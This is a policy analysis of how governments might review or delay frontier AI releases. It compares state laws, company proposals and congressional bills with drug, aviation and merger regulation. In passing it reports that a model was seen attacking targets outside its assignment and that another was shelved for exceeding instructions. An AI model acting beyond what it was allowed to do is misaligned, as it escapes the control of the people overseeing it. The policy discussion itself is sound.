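Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and could not open it to everyone until 31 August, five and a half months later. The process has since become routine, and the administration had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. An approval system can therefore allow frequent releases. The rules cover only services offered to the public in China, so a company can train a model and use it internally without approval.

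### What California and New York dropped

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited companies from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no such prohibition. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

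SB 53 gives companies' own promises some legal force by requiring developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer promises in its framework to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready, releasing it early breaks the law. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. A company can also avoid this liability by not making the promise.

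New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this bar and brought the act close to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). It will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it will not give the state power to delay a release.

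### Anthropic's June proposal

Amodei proposed a stronger law in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He argues that frontier models, like airliners, need technical testing, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

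The details are in the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It concentrates on biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. One option would let a government agency act in four situations:

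- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or stop the company from releasing more models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

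Some of the options are much weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies it, whereas these options mostly apply after a release. One suggested limit would also stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The agency would have to wait until the company or an independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, so it could not have suspended Fable 5 as quickly as the Commerce Department did.

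Anthropic includes such limits to prevent officials from abusing the power. Another limit would require the agency to persuade a court before imposing any remedy. In an emergency, an order could take effect immediately but would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

### The five principles of 30 November

By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to step in earlier. His second pacing essay proposes five principles for a law. The first would require companies to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. The second would require testing by the government or by private organisations it licenses. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use through a defined procedure if the risk was unacceptable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

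The third principle would make embedded evaluators compulsory. The fourth would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Under the fifth, an agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds and matching safety standards. It could block a model that crossed a threshold without meeting the standard, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. Most of the delay would depend on where the thresholds were set, but Diario TI notes that Amodei does not propose any specific ones.

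Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the leading companies already test their models, so a law requiring tests achieves little unless a bad result has consequences. Blocking the release could be one such consequence, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a bad result.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, argues that the law would protect Anthropic from competition. It notes that Anthropic's draft legislation sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while today's frontier models use about 10^27 and the California and New York laws start at 10^26. A threshold at 1% of the frontier could catch many smaller models, but the June framework covers only companies that also meet the revenue or spending test, which would exempt most start-ups.

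Anthropic's lobbying gives critics a better reason for doubt. Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. But Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that an Anthropic draft bill that became known in October would have overridden state laws. Under the June framework, a federal law could do so only if it was at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says Anthropic is lobbying for minimal oversight, whatever the essays propose.

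### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published a week before Anthropic's framework, proposes that CAISI test the most capable models before release. The test would become compulsory once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

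Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, accepts that this avoids putting "a single government censor" between a company and its customers. Her main objection is that if CAISI is too busy to test a model before the deadline, the model is released untested. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. She also notes that publishing a warning does not stop the release, and that suing a company after a catastrophe does not undo the catastrophe.

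OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, it argues that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise and access. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws immediately while CAISI might need years to develop its tests, and that companies would face few binding rules in between.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal on 30 November, calling for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does.

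One suggested measure of capability is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among eight equally likely continuations. More capable models usually have lower scores. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI will publish its own progress on this measure.

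A legal limit would need a more dependable measure than perplexity. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's scores, because they come from its internal code. The essay does not propose an initial limit or explain who would verify compliance and punish violations. It relies on agreement among companies, whereas the June blueprint assigned testing to a government body.

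### The bills before Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much stricter bill on 23 September. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. It would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence.

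A violation could bring up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face forced dissolution, a "corporate death penalty". With penalties this severe, the definition of superintelligence matters. The sponsors' press release, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* quotes a summary that also includes systems that "match" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could plausibly apply the second definition to models already on sale.

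Casar renewed his call for a ban the day Amodei published his second essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Two other proposals are less drastic. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced model, but not to pass the tests. Developers who deployed without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The Great American AI Act, a draft from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require companies to report incidents. Khan estimates that the draft implies funding of about $100 million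 a year for CAISI.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. That should help bills on AI oversight get hearings and votes, but Trump, who has resisted stronger oversight, can veto legislation until his term ends in January 2029. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate before they reach him, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The Sanders and Casar bill comes from the Democrats' progressive wing, so a Democratic majority would not guarantee its passage.

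Bipartisan measures have better prospects. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills. Incident reporting seems the most likely to pass, since OpenAI's blueprint and the Obernolte and Trahan draft both include it, but it would not delay a release.

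| Law or proposal | What it covers | If nobody has decided | Power to block a release | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models presumed risky above 10^25 FLOP | Company may launch | Yes | Unclear |
| China's 2023 rules | Public services that could influence opinion | Company waits | Yes | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Company may launch | No | Company reports risks |
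| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable models | Company may launch after the deadline | No | Periodic outside assessments |
| Anthropic's June framework | Large developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | Company may launch | Yes, on four grounds | Company reports on the riskiest |
| Amodei's November principles | Frontier companies | Not specified | Yes | Agency can block |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Advanced AI systems | Company waits | Yes | Development paused |

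### When does a review start, and how long does it last?

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a company knows before a training run begins roughly how much computing power it will use. But the threshold becomes less useful as better methods let developers train a dangerous model with less computing power. For that reason, Anthropic suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities. A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger, but the company may not know until late in training whether it will have to wait to release the model.

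Lawmakers also have to decide which updates need a new review. OpenAI wants clear thresholds so that small changes can go out quickly. But GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, would have looked like a small change.

The length of the review matters more for AI than for most products. Anthropic's three Fable releases in 2026 came 84 and 69 days apart. If a 90-day review of Fable 5 had begun on its release date, 9 June, it would have ended on 7 September, six days after the model's replacement was ready. A 30-day review would have delayed each version by at most a month, or less if officials had started by reviewing an early copy.

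An agency with a short review deadline needs enough reviewers to meet it. If five companies each submit four models a year, the agency would have an average of about 1.6 models under review with 30-day reviews (20 × 30 ÷ 365) and about five with 90-day reviews. Submissions would be more frequent in some periods, such as during Google's run of Gemini 4 releases, so an agency staffed for the average would soon fall behind.

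### What does silence mean?

American drug law has tried both letting companies sell a drug unless the regulator objects and requiring the regulator's approval first. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960, the FDA assigned Frances Kelsey to review an application for the sedative thalidomide. She found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each incomplete answer restarted the 60 days. The company was still waiting when doctors in Europe and Australia discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American.

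Kelsey succeeded only because she could restart the 60-day review period. A busier or less stubborn reviewer might have let it run out, and the drug would have gone on sale by default. In 1962 Congress changed the default, so that a company must wait until the FDA approves its drug.

The FDA still treats silence as permission for clinical trials. A company that wants to test a new drug on people submits its plans and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. This makes some sense because a trial exposes a limited number of closely observed patients, while general sale can expose millions of people. An AI law could similarly let a staged release to vetted organisations proceed after a deadline unless the regulator objects, but require explicit approval for general release.

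Merger law offers a compromise closer to Khan's extension. Companies planning a large merger in the United States notify the government and usually wait 30 days before going ahead. If officials ask for more information, the wait continues until after the companies have supplied it. Most mergers pass quickly, and officials can spend longer on the few that worry them.

### What deadlines did to drug approval

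By the early 1990s, companies and patients were complaining that the FDA took too long to approve useful drugs. In 1992, Congress let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications. The FDA used the money to hire more reviewers and promised to decide most cases by a deadline, now ten months for an ordinary new drug and six for one that promises a major improvement. For entirely new drugs, that period starts after a 60-day initial check. If the FDA misses the deadline, the drug still can't go on sale, but the agency has to explain itself to Congress and the industry when the fee programme comes up for renewal.

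The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002). Companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, 3.47% of the new drugs approved between 1993 and 2000, compared with 3.10% of those approved in the eight years before the fees, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

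Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn took away at most 56,000 years, assuming that faster reviews caused all of that harm. If these estimates are right, patients had lost far more years of life to the old system's slower reviews than those reviews saved.

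But the deadline may have caused problems. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs in the last two months before a deadline, and that companies were more likely to withdraw those drugs for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter and other co-authors found a similar pattern in a larger 2012 study. The pattern may have arisen because reviewers hurried, or because difficult applications took the longest to review.

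An AI agency could copy the fees and deadlines, but ten months would be too long for a review. A drug stays the same for decades, whereas a ten-month review of Fable 5 would have ended after Anthropic had replaced the model twice. Fees could help solve CAISI's staffing problem. Khan argues that its main expense would be experts whom AI companies also want to hire, and a few million dollars per review is a small cost for a company that spends billions on training.

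### Proof, grounds and appeals

Drug companies have to prove that their product is safe and effective, whereas under the EU's AI Act the Commission has to justify removing a model. Who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer with that burden would have to wait, but a regulator with it would probably have to allow the release.

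The law also has to specify what must be proved. A drug trial compares patients who take a medicine with patients who don't, using a measure agreed on beforehand. Nobody can run a similar trial of whether a model will cause a catastrophe. Khan points out that loss of control and self-improvement have no accepted measures. A law that required proof of safety in these areas could block every new model, while one that required proof of danger might never block any.

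A short list of grounds for delaying or blocking a release makes decisions more predictable, but the agency can't respond to a danger that nobody thought to include. The executive order of June 2026, for example, covers only hacking. A standard such as "unacceptable risk" is broad enough to cover unforeseen dangers but gives the official in charge much more discretion.

A company needs some way to challenge a refusal, but even a fast court appeal could outlast a typical lead over rivals, so the company could lose its advantage even if it won. Most companies would probably change the model and apply again instead, as drug companies usually do. Under Anthropic's proposal, an emergency order would expire unless a court upheld it, which would put some of the time pressure on the government.

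None of this covers a model before anyone applies to release it. Both precedents have rules for that stage, since the FDA oversees human trials and the FAA must authorise test flights. AI companies can usually use an unreleased model internally without permission. The November principles would change this, but officials would need inside access to know when internal use had begun, whereas they can see a product launch.

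### The 737 MAX had passed its review

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets the manufacturer's employees approve much of the work on its behalf. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in 2012 and received it in March 2017. By November 2016, the FAA had handed 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing's approval unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45.

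The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. Boeing first told the FAA that the software could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and many of the FAA staff who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. A faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

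Five years of review had not prevented this, because officials were partly reviewing a version of the software that no longer existed. An AI regulator would face the same danger if a company retrained a model or loosened its filters after the test. To rely on an approval, the regulator would need to know which version it covered and what the company had changed since.

The FAA could also have grounded the aircraft sooner. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After a second MAX crashed, China grounded the aircraft within a day, and the FAA followed two days later, after most other countries. It did not let the MAX carry passengers again for 20 months.

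Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020, and later approvals took much longer. Boeing had expected to deliver a smaller version, the MAX 7, in 2019, but the FAA had still not certified it at the end of 2025. Some of the delay came from new technical problems, and some from officials who were no longer willing to rely on Boeing's assurances.

Amodei would let the government either test models itself or license private organisations to do it. A licensed evaluator from outside the company would be more independent than Boeing's own employees were, but the agency would still need enough experts to notice when the evaluator was wrong. Khan doubts that the agency needs private evaluators at all. She counts only about five frontier developers in the United States, few enough for the government to test their models directly.

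The FAA has also used a power that resembles Amodei's fifth principle. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the agency limited Boeing to making 38 of the 737 MAX a month until its quality control improved. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Airlines kept flying their existing aircraft after inspecting them, and Boeing kept delivering new ones.

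## Can there be oversight without giving a regulator control of the pace?

An outside body that examines a model before release has some control over timing if any of its findings could delay the launch. The developer keeps full control of the date only if it would launch on the same day whatever the examiners found.

An outsider's share of control over the pace can be small, however. It depends on whether the outsider can delay a model for two weeks or indefinitely, over one listed danger or for any reason, and with or without a judge's agreement. Oversight can also make a model safer without changing its release date, as when OpenAI patched the monitoring flaws that outside evaluators found in the summer. An agency that can stop one faulty model doesn't set the pace of the whole industry unless it can also delay sound models or decide how many are released.

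People disagree about where oversight becomes control of the pace. *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, an older paper from the AI safety company Conjecture, dismisses evaluations that cannot stop a training run as "a policy measure with no teeth". When the White House was considering reviews before launch, eWeek's *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch* reported that technology executives were split over how to design a review that gave officials an early look but no final say.

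### Do officials know enough?

A developer usually knows its model better than any official does. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, starts by distinguishing risk, whose probability people can estimate, from uncertainty, where they don't know what might go wrong. Even developers with full access to their models can't predict when the models will make things up, so AEI doubts that a government programme could certify a model as safe, and a certificate might only give people false confidence.

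This is a good argument against certificates, but a weaker one against a power to refuse. An official can act on a fault that somebody has already found without foreseeing everything a model might do. Uncertainty is also no reason to leave the decision to the developer, who is just as uncertain. Officials sometimes know more than the developer. The NSA knows things about foreign hackers that no AI company does, and UK AISI saw GPT-6 Astra attack targets outside its assignment, although OpenAI's own test had found no such fault.

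The action against Claude Fable 5 in June fits the argument better, since officials seem to have reacted to a report about one model without checking whether older models could do the same. Better tests would have helped, but many don't exist yet. Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), points out that OpenAI's blueprint has to be carried out in sequence, because its most important duties can't work until somebody builds the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor organisations. For now, officials are better placed to answer a narrow question, such as whether a model can break into a certain kind of network, than to judge whether it is safe overall.

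### Blame for harm but not for delay

Officials can expect more blame for approving a harmful model than for delaying a useful one. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argues that requiring approval has held back promising medicines and would do the same to AI.

In a simple illustrative model, let b be the benefit a decision-maker feels from releasing a safe model a month sooner, and h the harm they feel from releasing a dangerous one. They would favor release when the probability that the model is dangerous is below b/(b + h).

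| Decision-maker | b | h | Releases if the probability of danger is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everything | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Official who feels all the harm and a tenth of the benefit | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Company that keeps half the benefit and pays for a twentieth of the harm | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |

Moving the decision from this company to this official would replace a strong bias towards release with a strong bias towards delay.

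Other professionals behave like the official. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) warns of surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing sicker patients. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart-bypass surgery, surgeons and hospitals shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse.

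But people who suffer from delay can make themselves visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs, and the agency soon created quicker routes for treatments of life-threatening diseases. An AI company with millions of paying customers can draw at least as much attention to a delay. A regulator's bias towards delay would probably be worst for a small developer whose model nobody has used yet.

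### Who would write the rules?

TechRadar reports that JD Vance, the US vice president, said he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues more specifically that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

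The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same complaint about compliance costs and also questions the evaluators' independence. It traces some of METR's money to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Hot Air goes further, claiming that Anthropic and its circle directly control the institutions that would do the regulating. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which doesn't fit that claim. The ties are still a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to choose its evaluators.

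The history of American airlines helps distinguish safety rules from rules that protect incumbents. From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares, and it didn't let any new company join the big carriers on the main routes. Congress then ended the control of routes and fares but kept the FAA's safety approvals, and dozens of new airlines started flying.

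An AI law could make the same division by forbidding the regulator from considering whether the market needs another model or how a release would affect competitors. Incumbents could still lobby for safety tests that only they can afford. Exempting small developers protects start-ups like Le Pogam's, but not a challenger that has just grown large enough to fall under the rules and has no influence over them.

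### Could a government misuse the power?

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, expects such officials to punish companies that the government dislikes. Londoño, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks retaliation is especially likely because AI can produce speech. The US Constitution also generally bars officials from requiring approval before publication, and this rule could apply to models if they count partly as speech, according to a report carried by the advocacy group Encode.

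The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk gave these fears some basis. But by May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models. The designation therefore looks more like a quarrel that officials were willing to set aside when they wanted the product than a settled judgement about security.

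A government might also keep the best models for itself. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, objects that the review under discussion in May would have given the NSA and other security bodies first access. An agency that can use a model while everyone else waits has a reason to prolong the wait, so it shouldn't decide how long the wait lasts. The NSA reportedly exploited one flaw in Windows for more than five years before it told Microsoft in 2017. The NSA's hacking tool then leaked, and attackers used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted hospitals across England.

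These arguments support limiting officials' discretion, but they don't show that a country is safer without a law. The Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic without any AI statute. Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". He thinks it may be worse than drug-style approval, which he also opposes, because a system created by Congress would at least involve public reasons and a chance to appeal. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand similarly demanded clear rules instead of "constantly changing dictates", according to Fortune (2026).

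Londoño also concludes that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is poor evidence for this, because Anthropic had let the government preview the model before release, as the law firm HSF Kramer recounts in *License to model* (2026).

### Why not leave it to the companies?

The company in the calculation above releases too readily because other people bear most of the harm, as in Gan's model. Officials are biased toward delay, but voters can at least replace the politicians who appoint them.

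American voters seem willing to accept some delay. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. It adds that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. These figures show support for rules, but not for any particular agency or length of delay.

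Companies can also abandon limits they set for themselves, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A law is harder to drop, which is an advantage if the limit is sensible and a drawback if it isn't. Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues worry about that drawback in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, and want the government to prepare for a slowdown without creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. If research automation crosses a dangerous threshold, they propose giving companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work and trying to speed up the spread of existing AI.

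### Publication without a veto

The lightest design requires developers to publish their risk assessments but lets them choose the release date. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a comparable arrangement for legislation in Sweden, where a council of senior judges publishes an opinion on whether certain bills are sound before parliament votes on them. The judges can't stop the vote, but because their opinion is published, the public can see if the government ignores it.

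The Swedish opinion appears before the vote, whereas California lets a developer publish its report on the day of release, when it is too late for customers and officials to influence the launch. A law could instead require publication ten days before release. Legislators would set the same wait for every developer, and no official could lengthen it for a company out of favour. Developers would otherwise control their own release schedules.

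Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game if they wanted to. He thinks that, at best, readers would notice the gaming. Publication can also lead to a stricter system than legislators intended. The Cato Institute warns that voluntary standards can become compulsory in practice once government buyers, courts and business partners start to expect them. Some control then passes to whoever writes the standards.

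### Conditions that a developer can meet at its own speed

Under this design, a developer may release a model as soon as it meets a published standard. A company that prepares early loses no time, and nobody in government chooses the date. Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that includes a condition of this kind by requiring companies to be able to throttle their models. Companies could build and rehearse that ability long before a launch, although Stephen Casper, a Harvard computer scientist, knows of no public evidence that any company has held the equivalent of a fire drill. The bill would also let top federal officials order a shutdown, which would give them much more control over timing.

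The people who set the standard still have a lot of influence over the pace. Every competent company can meet a requirement for a working off switch within weeks or months, but a requirement to prove that a model will never deceive anyone amounts to a ban, because nobody can meet it.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have a regulator set minimum standards based on industry practice, the government's technical analysis and independent research. Standards could never fall below a level already set. This would stop companies from lobbying to weaken them, but it would also prevent the regulator from relaxing a requirement that turned out to be useless and slow. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which is a long time in this industry to keep a bad requirement.

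### Short clocks

A 30-day review that always ends in release lets the reviewer delay each model by at most 30 days. If Anthropic had waited the full period before each of its three Fable releases in 2026, each version would have arrived 30 days later, but the gaps between them would have stayed the same. As long as models don't have to queue for review, a fixed review period delays releases without making them less frequent, so an official could not use it to slow the industry more each year.

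Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) warns of much longer delays, noting that FAA safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. A short review deadline would address this concern, but it would mean little if officials could restart the count whenever they found an application incomplete, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. The law would also have to limit restarts.

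### Narrow grounds, written reasons and a judge

A government could be allowed to block models only for listed dangers and with a court's approval, as Anthropic suggested in June. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the company's draft bill aims to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model if an independent evaluator's assessment supports the request. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

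The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, proposes letting the executive branch restrict a model temporarily. Officials would have to disclose what they had done, companies could challenge the restriction in court, and Congress could overrule it.

It matters a great deal whether officials must win in court before stopping a model or can stop it first and defend the decision afterward. If the court takes 60 days to decide, a suspect model could stay on sale for all 60 days under the first rule, but might be unavailable for all 60 under the second. In emergencies, American judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side, and it normally lasts no more than 14 days unless they extend it. A similar order for AI would let officials stop a model the same day if one judge agreed, and then require them to justify a longer delay within two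 weeks. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, so a court is a weaker check there than in an ordinary dispute.

Allowing a regulator to act only on narrow grounds also leaves gaps. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A tendency to exceed instructions, like the one that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, might never look imminent enough to qualify. Mowshowitz also objects that the draft's federal standard is too weak to justify overriding state laws. A narrow federal power that overrides those laws could leave the country with less oversight overall.

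### Separating the tester from the decision-maker

One body could write the standards, another could test the models, and a third could decide what to do about the results. If officials set a standard before they know which company will fail it, they will find it harder to target an enemy. Testers with no power over the release have less reason to fear blame for what happens afterwards.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order them. The Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal.

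British organisations disagree about whether the same body should test AI models and regulate the companies that make them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that making UK AISI a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, wants UK AISI to become an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. Companies currently choose to let UK AISI test their models, and they may share less with a body that could punish them. A law could make them share more, but it would also give them a reason to share only what was required.

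Under the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan US bill that Mother Jones describes, independent verifiers would alert the commerce secretary to a catastrophic risk, and the secretary could then shut down use of the model. This would give the secretary better information and make it harder to act on a whim, but the secretary would still control the timing once an alert arrives.

### Private regulators under licence

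In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules, but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and faster ways of reaching the required results. The government would supervise them and withdraw the licences of those that failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a United Nations scientific panel on AI includes regulatory markets among its options.

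*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests a voluntary version, in which a government-authorised private body certifies developers, who then gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. California's SB 813 took a similar approach. Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects that approach and thinks complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability.

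In a regulatory market, the private regulator controls the timing of each release, but a developer that finds it too slow can hire another. This pressures regulators to be quick, and also to be lenient. The government can resist the leniency only if it notices bad results, and with a catastrophe that happens once in decades, it has nothing to measure until the catastrophe has happened.

Europe's system for medical devices shows that private certifiers can miss fraud and that a shortage of them can delay products. The maker of a higher-risk device chooses a private certifier from those that governments have authorised, and can't sell the device without its certificate. One certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU later demanded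 much more of certifiers, and fewer of them qualified. This had the unintended effect of slowing the arrival of medical devices. Manufacturers often waited more than a year for certificates, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for meeting its new rules, some to the end of 2028.

### A cap on risk

The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, has proposed that the government cap the risk that developers may create. Outside assessors would estimate that risk. Developers could use any method to bring the estimate below the cap, and officials wouldn't choose tests or release dates.

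Governments already set limits of this kind in other industries. CFG, a European think tank, compared nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable. The US nuclear regulator, for example, uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate a reactor's rate of core damage from long records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail.

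A cap on the risk of each release isn't enough, because the risks add up. AIGI (2025), an Oxford University research group, points out that society accepts the risk from all AI companies together, while most discussion concerns individual ones. Suppose each release may carry a 1% chance of catastrophe and companies make 20 releases a year. If all of them use the full allowance and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep the yearly total at 1%, each release could carry only about 0.05%. The government could instead set one total for the industry, but early releases would use up part of it, later ones might have to wait, and whoever divided the total would be rationing releases.

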